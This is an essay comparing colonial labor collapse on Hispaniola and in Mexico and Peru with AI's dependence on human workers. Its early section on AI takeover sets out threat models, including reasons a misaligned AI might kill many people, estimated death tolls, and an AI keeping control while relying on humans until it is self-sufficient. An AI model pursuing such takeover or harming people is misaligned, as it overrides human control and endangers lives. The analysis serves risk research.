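# Epidemics that destroyed colonizers' labor supply, and AI's dependence on human workers

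## What the colonial comparison claims about AI

In the sixteenth century, Spain and Portugal colonized much of the Americas, and the colonists lived largely off the work of Indigenous people. Enormous numbers of these people died, many from smallpox and other diseases the colonists brought, and others from war, hunger and overwork. The deaths also hurt the colonizers, who had relied on Indigenous workers to mine gold and plant food. Artificial intelligence (AI) depends on people in a loosely similar way, because human workers make the computer chips and run the power stations it needs. The comparison bears on whether an AI that gained power over people, and had no concern for them, would be stopped from killing them by its need for workers. Historians have studied the colonial half of the comparison and AI researchers the other half, but hardly anyone has studied the two together.

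### Who did the work in the colonies

The Spanish Crown was short of cash and conquered its empire by licensing private expeditions rather than sending a professional army. The expedition leaders mostly paid their own way, as Abad and Maurer explain in *Forced Labor in Colonial Spanish America* (2021), and they expected a return. The Crown wanted them to stay as settlers and wanted revenue for itself. Gold came first, on Hispaniola, the Caribbean island that Haiti and the Dominican Republic now share. Silver followed at Potosí in modern Bolivia in 1545 and around Zacatecas in Mexico a year later, and the Crown took a fifth of the silver mines' output.

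The colonizers needed workers to dig all this out and others to feed the diggers. Bartolomé de las Casas, a Spanish friar who became the best-known critic of the conquest, described how governors on Hispaniola made the Indians build the Spaniards' houses, dig their fields and do many unnecessary jobs as well (the National Humanities Center reprints the passage in English). The Portuguese in Brazil wanted workers for sugar, which takes heavy labor at every stage from the field to the refining.

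Las Casas also preserved a 1505 remark by Christopher Columbus that Abad and Maurer placed at the start of their study. Columbus wrote that the Indians of Hispaniola "were and are its very wealth", because they tilled the land, fed the Christians, dug the gold and did "all the work which men and beasts usually do". He had lost his governorship and was petitioning the king for money he believed the Crown owed him. The remark comes from a list of his losses, in which he complained that most of the island's people had died since he left and that their deaths had cost him a great deal of income.

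Monteiro reports in *Labor Systems, 1492-1850* that both crowns insisted on wages for free workers, but free Indians often refused to work for wages alone, however high the pay looked to employers. So the colonizers used force. In 1501 the Spanish monarchs instructed the expedition of Nicolás de Ovando, Hispaniola's new governor, to compel the Indians to work and to pay them whatever wage seemed just.

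The main early device was the encomienda, a Crown grant entitling a Spanish colonist (the encomendero) to labor or tribute from a named group of indigenous people. In return, he had to protect them and have them converted to Christianity. On paper, they remained free subjects of the Crown. The encomendero could not legally sell them, rent them out or move them elsewhere, and he could not count on passing them down to his descendants. Yeager (1995), in *Encomienda or Slavery?*, argues that these restrictions had the perverse effect of encouraging colonists to use up native labor more quickly. A colonist who could not sell his workers or count on leaving them to his descendants had less to gain from keeping them healthy.

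A labor draft put royal officials in charge instead. They forced communities to send a share of their men to work in rotation, a system called repartimiento in Mexico and mita in Peru. For some decades, Mexican communities sent one or two percent of their tribute-payers at a time, for a week each. The mita was much heavier. It took a seventh of the adult men in the communities under it for a year, mostly to work in faraway mines. Draftees were paid, generally poorly, and were supposed to be free to go home when their term ended.

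Slaveowners faced far fewer restrictions. They could buy people, sell them, and ship them to wherever their labor would earn the most. Hernán Cortés, the conqueror of Mexico, moved his workforce from a failing venture in Tehuantepec to the mines at Taxco, which Monteiro notes was possible only because the workers were slaves. Spaniards enslaved many indigenous people before the Crown banned the practice in 1542. The ban did not cover Africans, and slave traders eventually sold as many as four million of them in Brazil alone. In the comparison, substitute labor is whatever can do the dead workers' jobs, which was enslaved Africans in the colonies and would be robots in the case of AI.

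### Misaligned AI and AI takeover

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend and would reject. This could happen by accident. Developers train a modern AI by reinforcing some behavior and discouraging other behavior, rather than programming its goals directly, so it may end up pursuing something that only resembled the intended goal during training.

An AI takeover means AI systems gaining lasting control over the world against human wishes, whether or not people die. It matters to the colonial comparison that the definition doesn't require deaths, because the Spaniards took control of Mexico against its people's wishes but wanted those people alive and working.

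Still, many people who worry about takeover expect it to kill on a huge scale. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) notes that hundreds of leading scientists, AI developers and other public figures have warned that AI could cause human extinction. (The paper uses "omnicidal" for events that kill all or almost all humans.) Even researchers who argue against shutting down AI development, writing in Scientific American, grant that it is not absurd to say AI could one day kill everyone.

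In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt gives three reasons an AI might kill large numbers of people. Killing them might make a takeover more likely to succeed, or help the AI keep power afterwards. The deaths might instead be a byproduct of industry, if AIs with full control covered the planet in factories and power plants or boiled off the oceans. People would then die much as wildlife dies when a city expands. Finally, an AI might actively want people dead or changed beyond recognition, though Greenblatt considers this unlikely.

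Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs did take over, about half of the people now living would die, averaged over better and worse outcomes, and the chance of human extinction would be around 25 percent. He calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. He is relatively optimistic largely because keeping humans alive through an industrial expansion would probably take well under a billionth of the resources an AI could eventually reach, so even a faint preference for doing it might be enough. He thinks such a preference is perhaps 85 percent likely. A reader who commented on the notes put the likelihood at no more than 10 or 15 percent.

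The colonial comparison offers a different reason for hope, even if the commenter is right. An AI that cared nothing for people might still keep them alive because it needed them to work. Greenblatt makes a similar point in one line of Redwood Research's notes, saying that killing fewer people might help an AI keep human allies for a transitional period.

### The argument in four premises

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, suggested in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as if "everybody on the face of the Earth suddenly falls over dead". AI Impacts, a research group, replied in a blog post that in anything like today's society this would destroy the AI too, because nobody would be left to run the power plants or make new chips when the old ones wore out. The post calls killing all humans "suicide for the TAI" (transformative AI, roughly an AI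 powerful enough to remake society).

Put generally enough to cover a Spanish mine owner as well as a machine, the argument runs as follows:

1. The agent needs the population's labor.
2. Mass death removes that labor faster than the agent can replace it.
3. The agent foresees this, and controls whether the deaths happen.
4. The agent cares enough about its own future to hold back.

Therefore the agent will not cause mass death.

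"Agent" here means anyone or anything that acts on goals. "Mass death" can refer to very different death tolls. AI Impacts means the death of every human at once, whereas in Mexico and Peru, according to Abad and Maurer, between a third and nine-tenths of the original population died, so some workers remained. An agent might easily survive losing a third of its workforce but not losing all of it, so premise 2 can be true of one death toll and false of another.

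The first premise is about labor, so it would not hold for a colonizer who wanted only the land, or for an AI that wanted only the raw materials under people's feet.

The second claim compares how fast workers die with how fast they can be replaced. An owner who could buy a new workforce within a month would lose money when the old one died, but he would not be short of workers for long. To replace people, an AI would need both robots and the skill to use them well. AI Impacts stresses that much of the know-how behind advanced chips exists only in engineers' minds and passes between them through apprenticeship, so an AI would not gain it just by having robot hands as good as human ones.

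The third premise combines foresight and control, but a person can have one without the other. A mine owner may foresee that smallpox is about to ruin him but be unable to stop it. Or he may be able to ease his workers' load but not realize until too late how many of them the work is killing.

The fourth does not require an AI to fear death or feel anything. AI Impacts reasons that an AI with long-term goals of any kind has a reason to survive, because it cannot pursue them once it stops running. An AI with no long-term goals might not care whether it survives, but AI Impacts thinks it would also have less reason to grab resources and kill people. AI Impacts concedes that some humans commit murder-suicide and that an AI might do the equivalent.

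The conclusion has limits even if all four premises are true. It concerns deaths and doesn't rule out a takeover. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, finds it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control of it while still relying on humans for key physical tasks. The conclusion is also temporary. In the discussion of *The AI Apocalypse Myth*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, one participant says that AIs exterminating humanity would be "committing mass suicide". The reply is that this is probably true today but will stop being true once machines can run the mines, factories and power grids themselves, the stage at which Cotra calls AI "self-sufficient".

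### Costly, fatal, and "will not happen"

People who make this argument, and people who attack it, tend to slide between three different claims.

The weakest claim is that the agent would lose something from mass death. Columbus complained to the king that the Indians had died and his income had shrunk, but he survived the loss. Almost any agent that uses people's labor will lose something when they die, so the claim is easy to establish and does not settle much. The agent may also gain from the deaths, for instance because nobody is left to resist it. If L is what the agent loses from the deaths, measured by its own goals, and G is what it gains, then the claim is true whenever L is greater than zero, but the deaths are self-defeating only when L is greater than G.

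Calling mass death fatal means that the agent itself would not survive it, or that its colony or machines would stop working for good. AI Impacts means this when it speaks of suicide. Whether the claim is true depends mostly on timing. A power grid or a data center (a building full of the computers that AI runs on) can keep going for a while on its stocks and spare parts after the people who maintain it are gone. If the agent can get substitute labor working within this period, the run-down time, the deaths harm it, perhaps ruinously, but are not fatal.

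*No, AI Does Not Pose an Existential Risk to Humanity* (Economics from the Top Down, 2023), by the political economist Blair Fix, makes a very strong version of the prediction that mass death will not happen. Fix argues that humans maintain the "body" that an AI's "mind" depends on, and that until that body can sustain and reproduce itself, the existential risk from AI (the risk that it wipes out humanity, or ruins its future for good) is "precisely zero". His argument is shorter than the one built on the four premises. He expects people to shut down any system that goes rogue, rather than expecting the AI to show restraint. But an AI's dependence on workers does not by itself establish that people would manage to shut it down in time.

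In the four-premise version, the prediction depends on the agent's own choice, so it needs premises 3 and 4 however large the loss would be. An agent that is short-sighted, or that cannot stop what it has started, may cause deaths that destroy it. An agent that sees L clearly, controls the outcome and acts on its long-term interest will hold back whenever L exceeds G, even if it could have survived the deaths.

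Las Casas wrote in *Historia de las Indias* that the Spaniards who held Indians on Hispaniola regretted the Indians' deaths only because they left the gold mines and other enterprises short of workers. Even so, he wrote, the Spaniards treated the survivors with no more compassion than before.

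## Hispaniola: the collapse of the first colonial workforce

Hispaniola, the colony Las Casas was writing about, was the first place in the Americas where Spaniards used up a workforce. The Taíno who lived there grew enough food for themselves and lived in villages under hereditary chiefs called caciques. Columbus brought about 1,500 settlers to the island in 1493. Twenty-five years later, fewer than 20,000 Taíno were left, according to the online exhibit *The Early Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade* (Lowcountry Digital History Initiative), and colonists were pressing the Crown for enslaved Africans to replace them.

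### From gold to sugar

Columbus first tried to make money from the Taíno by exporting them. In 1495 he loaded 500 onto ships for Spain, and 300 survived the voyage, according to the Lowcountry Digital History Initiative's *The Spanish and New World Slavery*. The monarchs soon stopped this. Around 1496 Columbus began assigning caciques (chiefs) to particular settlers instead. The details are unclear, but Monteiro thinks the arrangement mostly relied on alliances, in which a cacique temporarily sent workers to a Spaniard's yucca fields or gold diggings.

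The arrangement under which chiefs supplied food and workers broke down after Governor Ovando arrived in 1502 with some 2,500 people to feed. Several chiefs refused to provide either. Ovando sent armed expeditions against two of the regions that resisted, partly to get captives for the newcomers, and in 1505 he made the first general distribution of the island's people among the colonists.

The workforce was already shrinking. Soon after the distribution, Ovando asked the Crown to let him raid the "useless islands nearby", meaning the Lesser Antilles, and bring their people to Hispaniola. The Crown had been widening the legal grounds for enslaving Indians. In 1503 it made an exception to its general ban to allow the enslavement of Caribs, whom it considered cannibals. In 1504 it let colonists enslave groups that openly rejected Catholicism, and in 1506 it let them buy people whom other Indians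 had captured. When the people of Puerto Rico and Cuba began dying as the Taíno had, colonists there sent out their own raiding fleets. By 1515 fleets were raiding the coasts of Central and South America. Eight fleets left San Juan in Puerto Rico in 1516 alone, and some brought back hundreds of captives.

In 1514 an official named Rodrigo de Albuquerque redistributed the remaining Taíno. Monteiro gives the total as 26,289 people in 729 grants. Some royal officials and prominent settlers received far more people than anyone else, so fewer than 12 percent of the grants held more than 44 percent of the people. The king had 1,503 people in four grants and the Columbus family had 1,148 in another four, while most colonists' grants averaged about 23. *Sickness, Starvation, and Death in Early Hispaniola* (Cook 2002) gives slightly different totals for the same count (25,303 people and 733 holders)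 and reports that officials listed only 1,592 of them as young children.

Colonists were slow to settle on African slavery as a replacement for Taíno labor. By early 1503 Ovando had asked the Crown to stop sending enslaved Africans because the ones already on the island had escaped. The monarchs agreed in an order of March 29, 1503, according to First Blacks in the Americas' *Ladinos and Bozales*. Opinion changed as the Taíno died. In 1516 Las Casas proposed replacing them with Africans, who he believed were better suited to hard physical labor. He later took this back and used much of his *Historia de las Indias* to condemn the African slave trade. In 1517 Jeronymite friars sent by the Crown to run the island held an inquiry into how to keep the remaining Taíno alive and the colony going. The European population was still well under 4,000, and Cook reports that everyone at the inquiry was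 worried about the island's future.

King Charles opened the direct slave trade from Africa on August 18, 1518, when he licensed Lorenzo de Gorrevod, a member of his council, to send 4,000 enslaved men and women, in any proportion, to the Indies. Until then the Crown had admitted only slaves born under Christian rule, because it worried that others would spread their own religions among the Indians. Gorrevod or his agents could now ship captives straight from Guinea, as long as the captives became Christians on reaching the islands. The license also called for customs duties, and for a record of arrivals to enforce the limit of 4,000.

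Smallpox broke out on Hispaniola in December 1518, four months after Charles signed the license. The friars had just settled the surviving Taíno in about thirty new villages. In January 1519 they wrote to the king that almost a third of the Indians had died, and that there would be no gold that year if the disease lasted two more months. They asked him to let colonists import African men and women tax-free. The first known arrivals directly from Africa came only in the mid-1520s, according to the Lowcountry Digital History Initiative. Little (2018), writing for History.com, reports that the historians David Wheat and Marc Eagle have identified about 18 direct voyages in the first several years after the license.

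The loss of the Taíno damaged the colony but did not destroy it, and by about 1530 the island had a different workforce. The 18 largest sugar mills had 1,870 enslaved Africans, 427 Spanish wage earners and some 200 indigenous workers. Dominicana Online's *The sugar industry* notes that men who had held large encomiendas in the gold years profited from sugar. Sugar output rose from about 10,000 arrobas in 1520 to nearly 90,000 in 1580 (an arroba is roughly 11.5 kilograms). Many other colonists left, especially once the conquest of Mexico gave them better prospects.

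### Whether workers or gold ran out first

The gold economy might have failed even if the Taíno had survived. Cook notes that output never matched the promise of the first years, so the deposits may have been poor.

First Blacks in the Americas, drawing on the historian Carlos Esteban Deive, reports that gold output rose in the 1530s when colonists brought in large numbers of enslaved Africans. It fell again when the arrivals stopped and many of the Africans died of disease and exhaustion. This suggests that the mines were short of workers rather than gold, since extra workers would have made little difference if there had been little gold left to dig. In 1531 the local authorities twice asked the Crown to let colonists import Africans freely, apparently without getting a clear answer. The friars' letter of 1519 also suggests that a labor shortage was limiting production, though the friars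 were asking for slaves in the same letter and had reason to sound desperate.

A shortage of workers was therefore holding output down, at least by the 1530s. The island still had gold worth mining after most of the people who used to mine it were dead, though it was not necessarily plentiful. Miners may have needed more and more labor to get the same amount from poorer ground, in which case the shortages of labor and gold made each other worse.

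### How many Taíno there were, and what killed them

Modern estimates of Hispaniola's population in 1492 range from 60,000 to 8 million. Las Casas gave figures between 1 million and 3.5 million, which Cook does not trust. According to scholars cited in *The Decline of the Tainos, 1492-1542* (2021), Las Casas inflated the losses to make the king intervene, and encomenderos inflated them to get permission to import more Africans.

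Livi Bacci (2003), in *Las múltiples causas de la catástrofe*, tried to estimate the population without relying on witnesses. He considered how much food the island could have grown, how much gold Columbus had demanded as tribute, and how many miners it would have taken to produce the gold the Spaniards obtained. He also used the 362 caciques whom Albuquerque's officials listed by name in 1514. Chiefs inherited their position, so there were probably about as many twenty years earlier, each over a village of several hundred people. At 600 people per village, the total would be about 217,000. Livi Bacci concludes that the population was most likely between 200,000 and 300,000, and that fewer than 100,000 or more than 400,000 is improbable. Genetic research is also pushing estimates down, according to History Reclaimed's *The Myth of Millions. Rethinking Hispaniola Before Columbus*, which argues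 openly against the high figures.

| Year | Taíno on Hispaniola | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1492 | 200,000 to 300,000 | Livi Bacci's estimate |
| 1508 | 60,000 | Las Casas |
| 1510 | under 34,000 | distribution by Diego Colón, Columbus's son |
| 1514 | about 26,000 | Albuquerque's distribution |
| 1518 | under 20,000 | Lowcountry Digital History Initiative |

If these figures are roughly right, at least nine-tenths of the population had gone before smallpox arrived.

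Livi Bacci thinks the Spaniards' demands for food and labor explain a good deal of this, and he uses a simple model to show how. In the model, 3,000 Europeans and 150,000 Taíno live on the island in 1502, each European consumes three times as much as a Taíno, and each Taíno farmer grows only enough for one person. The Europeans consume 9,000 rations, which is everything 9,000 farmers grow, and those farmers have to eat too. Feeding the colony therefore takes 18,000 rations from the other Taíno, or about 13 percent of their food.

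The mines made it much worse. About a third of the able-bodied men, some 12,000 in the model, were digging gold instead of growing food. Feeding them took another 12,000 farmers, who also had to be fed. That brings the total to 42,000 rations taken from the remaining 117,000 people, or 36 percent of their food, a loss Livi Bacci calls unbearable.

He stresses that the model is theoretical, and its result depends heavily on the starting population. With ten times as many Taíno and the same number of miners, the burden would be only about 3 percent. The dispute over causes is therefore partly about how many people lived on Hispaniola in 1492. The larger that population was, the less of the decline Spanish demands can explain and the more disease must account for.

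Forced labor also reduced births. Men spent up to ten months a year at the mines, away from their wives, and Spaniards took Taíno women as concubines. Two of the towns had only about eight Taíno women for every ten men. By 1514 children under 14 made up only a tenth of the population. Some Taíno fled to the mountains, where there was little to eat, and others killed themselves or died in revolts. A population can shrink quickly without a single great disaster. Newson (1993), in *The Demographic Collapse of Native Peoples of the Americas, 1492-1650*, points out that a fall of 1 percent a year will halve a population in 70 years, and the Taíno were declining far faster than that.

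Other scholars believe that disease arrived with the second fleet in 1493. Francisco Guerra suggested in the 1980s that it was swine flu, carried by eight sows taken aboard in the Canary Islands. In his account, nearly all the settlers came down with high fevers that December, and the infection then spread to the Taíno. In 1999 he turned to typhus. Cook doubts both diagnoses because Spaniards had familiar words for the symptoms of each disease, and none of the witnesses used them. Most of Guerra's sources were not eyewitnesses, and Cook thinks neither disease would have spread easily in the warm Caribbean among people who kept themselves so clean.

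Cook does think other diseases were present from the start. In letters that resurfaced in the 1980s, Columbus mentioned that Taíno were dying of smallpox as the second fleet left Spain to take them home. The settlers also brought fevers. Cook thinks the record is thin because the Europeans were sick and dying themselves and had little inclination to write about the illnesses of the Taíno.

Vázquez de Ayllón, a witness at the 1517 inquiry who had come to the island around 1504, described deaths that are hard to explain by overwork alone. He said that Taíno women married to Spaniards ate well and did no work, yet most of them had died. He also said that Indians who herded livestock and grew cotton, in villages without mines, were dying as often as the miners. But he was arguing for permanent encomiendas, and his case was stronger if encomiendas were not causing the deaths.

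Livi Bacci's main objection to the disease theory is that nobody recorded a deadly epidemic before 1518, although friars, officials and colonists wrote a good deal about the state of the island. He also calculated that if smallpox infected everyone in a population of 1,000 with no immunity, killed half, and came back every ten years to kill half the children born since, about 200 people would remain after six epidemics and fifty years. Hispaniola lost a larger share than that in half the time, so smallpox alone would not account for the loss even if the disease had spread in 1493.

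Hunger and disease probably made each other worse. Exhausted, underfed people die more easily of infections, and people who are ill cannot plant crops. Cook lists overwork, malnutrition, bad water, disease and war together as causes. In a 2006 survey, *The Depopulation of Hispanic America after the Conquest*, Livi Bacci found that observers at the time also blamed a combination of causes. This matters for the third premise of the argument, which requires the agent to control whether the deaths happen. The colonists could not have cured smallpox, but they could have sent fewer men to the mines and left more of them to grow food.

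### Why self-interest did not protect the workers

The colonists knew that the Taíno were dying and that they themselves would be poorer for it, but they were less sure of the cause. Vázquez de Ayllón expected the decline to continue whatever anyone did, and called the Taíno "people who die just from living in order". Others saw a clear remedy. Pedro Mexia, a Franciscan, told the inquiry that 20,000 Taíno would become 100,000 in twenty years if the Spaniards left them free, but fewer than 2,000 if they stayed in encomiendas.

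Individual encomenderos had little reason to hold back because, by Yeager's account, the limits on inheritance and sale had weakened their incentive to do so. He adds that this reduced the Crown's revenue, as did the limits on moving workers, which kept them in places where they earned less.

Batchelder and Sanchez (2012), in *The encomienda and the optimizing imperialist*, examine the incentives in more detail. The first grants in a new colony usually lasted three to five years, and in practice nobody held the encomendero responsible for how many of his people survived the term. A slave owner who worked someone to death lost that person's future earnings or sale price, but an encomendero whose grant was about to expire left most of this loss to the next holder. A future holder who knew the grant would be his might have paid the current one to work people less harshly. The Crown could also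 have sold expired grants and let officials reward holders who kept their people healthy. Batchelder and Sanchez conclude that such deals were too difficult or expensive to make.

On Hispaniola the grants were insecure as well as short. General distributions took place in 1505, 1510 and 1514, and according to Livi Bacci, encomenderos who feared losing their Indians in the next one worked them harder. Juan Mosquera, an inspector, testified in 1517 that the three distributions he had lived through had done great harm to the land and to many Indians.

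Cheap replacements weakened the motive for restraint further. Suppose an encomendero can get extra gold worth *x* this year by working a man so hard that he dies. If spared, the man would do work worth *V* in later years, but there is only a probability *p* that the encomendero will still have him. If a raider will supply a new worker for a price *R*, the death costs the encomendero no more than *R*, however valuable the man's future work would have been. Leaving aside conscience, overwork pays whenever

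*x* > *p* × min(*V*, *R*).

If the man's future work is worth 100 pesos, the chance of keeping him is one in two, and a replacement costs 30 pesos, the encomendero expects to lose only 15 pesos by killing him. Insecure grants lowered the chance of keeping a worker (*p*), and slave raids lowered the cost of replacing him (*R*). But captives really cost more than their price, because those taken to a different disease environment died in disastrous numbers. Monteiro gives this as one reason the Spaniards lost interest in the Indian slave trade.

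The colonists were also competing for fewer and fewer people. An encomendero who rested his workers and fed them properly bore the full expense, but much of the benefit might go to a rival at the next distribution. Colonists with small grants could not legally buy more encomienda workers from those with large ones. Monteiro thinks the unequal grants, together with the deaths, helped drive colonists to organize raids.

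Colonists claimed that permanent ownership would solve the problem. Batchelder and Sanchez report that colonists in every new colony asked the Crown for perpetual encomiendas or the right to enslave Indians, sometimes offering large payments, and that the Crown always refused. Albuquerque's 1514 grants ran for two lifetimes, the holder's and an heir's, but very few of the Indians assigned under them lived that long.

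Ownership probably would not have been enough. In Paraguay the Spaniards began with outright slavery. *Coerced Labor and Free Peasantry* (Pastore, 1990) finds that it contributed to so many deaths that the Crown banned it and introduced encomiendas instead. The Africans who died of exhaustion in Hispaniola's mines were also slaves, whose owners could have sold them. Ownership makes a worker's death more expensive for whoever causes it, but an owner may still decide that the gold is worth more.

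Batchelder and Sanchez also argue that using up the workers suited the Crown. Spain had to defend any wealth it kept in the Americas against foreign attack, and gold in Spain was cheaper to protect than people on Hispaniola. Temporary grants encouraged colonists to turn labor into gold quickly. If this is right, the Crown gained more than it lost by using up the workers, even if their deaths ruined individual colonists.

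Yeager counts the same depletion as a real loss, which the Crown accepted because it wanted to secure its rule and disliked slavery on ideological grounds. A reply, *Government, taxation, coercion, and ideology* (1998), disputes his evidence and questions the ideological motive. Batchelder and Sanchez largely infer the Crown's purpose from the results of its policy. Their theory predicts that protection will come late, once few workers are left, and on Hispaniola it did. But it would also have come late if the Crown had been slow to respond to bad news.

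### The Laws of Burgos and the New Laws

In 1512, after friars denounced the cruelty on Hispaniola, the Crown tried to change how encomenderos behaved by issuing the Laws of Burgos. The laws kept the encomienda but specified the encomenderos' duties and restricted the kinds of work they could demand. Mining and carrying loads were the deadliest kinds. Colonists largely ignored the laws, and Abad and Maurer write that settlers on Hispaniola went on treating the Taíno as slaves in all but name.

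The people best placed to enforce the laws profited from breaking them. Royal officials were among the largest holders of grants in 1514, and the king had his own. The Crown also relied on the settlers to hold the island and send back gold, so it could not risk provoking them to revolt.

The Crown could not easily see what the encomenderos were doing. Batchelder and Sanchez suggest that it depended on the clergy for information, and that the clergy had both moral and financial reasons to complain. The Church collected a tithe on farm produce but not on gold, so it lost income whenever an encomendero moved his people from the fields to the mines. But good information was not enough. When the Jeronymite friars decided in 1518 to take Indians away from absentee encomenderos and settle them in their own villages, the encomenderos objected strongly and found allies at court. Smallpox then reached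 the villages before anyone could tell whether the plan would work.

Charles tried again in 1542 with the New Laws. Besides banning Indian slavery, they ended unpaid labor, put royal officials in charge of setting tribute, and forbade encomenderos to pass their grants to their children. By Yeager's reasoning, the inheritance ban gave encomenderos even less reason to keep their workers alive, so the reform depended even more on officials enforcing the limits on work. The encomenderos in Peru rebelled. The Crown defeated them but began granting exemptions, and colonists in Mexico and Peru kept some of their old privileges.

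The New Laws came too late to matter much for Hispaniola. Gonzalo Fernández de Oviedo, a chronicler who lived on the island, wrote that fewer than 500 descendants of the original Taíno were thought to remain there in 1548. Livi Bacci notes that others survived, often by having families with Spaniards, with Africans, or with Indians whom the raiders had brought from other islands.

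## Mexico and Peru: how mines and farms kept running with fewer workers

On the mainland the Spaniards again lost most of the people who worked for them, but this time the mines kept going. Peru produced about five times as much silver a year in the 1590s as in the 1560s, while its Indigenous population kept shrinking. The mainland started with far more people than Hispaniola, and mining needed only a small share of them. New ore and a new refining method also helped. Where workers still ran short, officials forced a larger share of the survivors to work, or employers paid more to attract workers.

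### Population and silver output

Nobody knows how many people lived in Mexico or Peru before the conquest. Newson's *Indian Population Patterns in Colonial Spanish America* reports one estimate of 25.2 million for central Mexico alone and another of 4.5 million for the whole country. Historians agree more about where the losses were worst. By the high estimate, the coast of central Mexico had one person left in 1568 for every 48 in 1518, while the high plateau had one for every six or seven. Noble David Cook estimates that Peru's coast lost about 94 percent of its people between 1520 and 1630, and its highlands about 74 percent. The worst losses were in places that mattered less to mining, because Peru's silver was in the highlands and much of Mexico's was in the north, where few people had ever lived.

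There is no decade-by-decade count of Peru's highlanders, so the population column below spreads Cook's estimated loss evenly over the 110 years, or about 12 percent a decade. The real losses came in bursts. The silver column averages the figures in Compendio de Historia Económica's *Producción de oro y plata (Perú y Charcas, 1531-1600)*, which has gaps in the 1550s and 1560s. Charcas is modern Bolivia, where Potosí lies, and the maravedí was a Spanish unit of account.

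| Decade | Highland population of Peru (1520 = 100) | Silver from Peru and Charcas (millions of maravedís a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1531–1540 | 83 | 139 |
| 1541–1550 | 73 | 461 |
| 1551–1560 | 65 | 641 |
| 1561–1570 | 57 | 541 |
| 1571–1580 | 51 | 968 |
| 1581–1590 | 45 | 2,668 |
| 1591–1600 | 40 | 2,831 |

Output then declined slowly. According to Compendio de Historia Económica's *Tráfico marítimo americano y el ritmo de extracción minera en Perú, 1531-1650*, the Crown's fifth of Peruvian mining brought in 4.2 million pesos in the 1560s, 14.5 million in the 1590s and still 9.4 million in the 1640s. Mexican silver output grew until about 1610 and dipped between roughly 1630 and 1670, while the Indigenous population of many parts of Mexico began to recover in the 1620s and 1630s. Output therefore rose while the population was collapsing and fell after recovery had begun, the opposite of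 what should have happened if the number of people alive had limited silver production.

The deaths could affect the mines this little because the mines employed few people compared with the population. Potosí, the largest, employed a little over 19,000 people directly in mining in 1603. If the Andes had only 3 million people before the conquest, which is near the low end of estimates, and lost three-quarters of them, Potosí's workers would still have been only 2.5 percent of the remaining 750,000.

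In the silver mines, then, mass death did not remove labor faster than the colonizers could replace it, so the second premise of the argument was false there. But the replacements were mostly survivors. Mine owners could outbid farmers for workers, or get officials to take them from villages, only because some people were still alive. The deaths still did economic damage. *The Fruits of El Dorado* (Abad and Palma, 2020) lists local labor shortages among the causes of large swings in the Crown's silver revenue, along with geology, enemy fleets and trouble getting mercury.

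### New ore and mercury

Potosí's first boom depended on rich ore near the surface. Indigenous miners dug it under contract, handing over a quota and keeping part of the rest, and smelted it in small wind-blown furnaces called guayras. By the 1550s the best ore was running out, and mine owners offered lower wages and smaller shares, which workers refused. Monteiro cites the historian Jeffrey Cole's finding that about 20,000 Indians lived in Potosí in 1561 but only 300 worked in the mines. The mines' labor shortage at that point therefore had more to do with pay than with deaths.

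Mercury made the poorer ore worth mining. In a process called amalgamation, workers crushed the ore to powder and mixed it with water, salt and mercury. The mercury bonded with the silver, and heating the mixture drove off the mercury and left the silver behind. Refiners in Mexico adopted the process in 1554 and those in Potosí in the early 1570s.

Amalgamation saved labor at one stage of silver production but created a need for it at others. Potosí needed water-driven mills to crush the ore, and many of the first men drafted there built the mills and the waterworks that powered them. Miners at Huancavelica in Peru dug the mercury, which poisoned them and drove some of them insane. Mine owners there could not attract enough volunteers at any wage. Silver mining also came to depend on mercury supplies. When supplies to Zacatecas dwindled in the late 1750s, the town lost as much as half its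 working population.

The new refining method (amalgamation) and Peru's enlarged labor draft arrived within a few years of each other, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the jump in output after 1575. Mines in northern Mexico adopted amalgamation and grew mainly with hired workers, which is partial evidence that a boom did not require a draft on the Peruvian scale. Oruro, another silver town in the Andes, got almost no draftees. Its mine owners had to pay more for labor than those in Potosí, but they stayed in business. At Potosí, the draft probably mattered more for lowering the cost of silver than for making its production possible.

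New deposits also made up for the decline of old ones. By Carlos Contreras's calculations, which Compendio de Historia Económica reprints, Peru's mines outside Potosí raised their output from about 1 million marks of silver in 1606–1615 to 6.9 million in 1636–1645 (a mark is roughly 230 grams). Potosí's output fell by almost a fifth in that time, but the total rose by more than half. The Crown's receipts fell over roughly the same period, so either Contreras's figures are too high or a lot of the new silver escaped tax.

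Potosí's long decline could have come from worse ore as much as from fewer workers. Its silver output fell from 7.8 million marks in 1594–1603 to under 3.7 million in 1677–1686, according to Compendio de Historia Económica's *Producción de plata aproximada según el mercurio introducido en Potosí (1593-1685)*. Registered silver per quintal of mercury (about 46 kilograms) dropped from 166 marks to 130. A shortage of miners would not by itself reduce the silver refiners got from each quintal, but poorer ore might. Smuggling would also lower the registered figure.

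### Mexico's weekly draft

The loss of people affected Mexico's farms more directly than its mines. The Crown set up the labor draft there in 1549 to replace the labor that encomenderos had been demanding. Each week, local officials brought the required number of men to a judge, who assigned them to employers. Crown officials set the wage. The quota was 2 percent of a community's tribute-payers during the weeding, irrigation and harvest seasons, and 1 percent for the rest of the year. Even at the higher rate, a man's turn came only about once a year. In the 1560s the draft supplied about 2,400 workers a week to 114 farms in the Valley of Mexico.

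Epidemics then struck between 1576 and 1581. Abad and Maurer write that officials afterwards had to quintuple the weekly quotas to maintain the supply of workers. They cite Monteiro, who writes only that the harvest quota had risen from 2 percent to 10 percent in some communities in the Valley of Mexico by the end of the century.

Deaths alone probably do not explain a rise that large. The epidemic roughly halved Mexico's Indigenous population, according to *Labor Scarcity, Land Tenure, and Historical Legacy*, so officials could have got the same number of workers by doubling the quota from 2 percent to 4 percent. They would have needed a quota of 10 percent only if four in five people had died.

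If the 2,400 workers drafted each week for the Valley of Mexico's farms before the epidemic were 2 percent of the men liable for the draft, there were 120,000 such men. If the epidemic halved that number to 60,000, a 10 percent quota would yield 6,000 workers a week, two and a half times as many as before.

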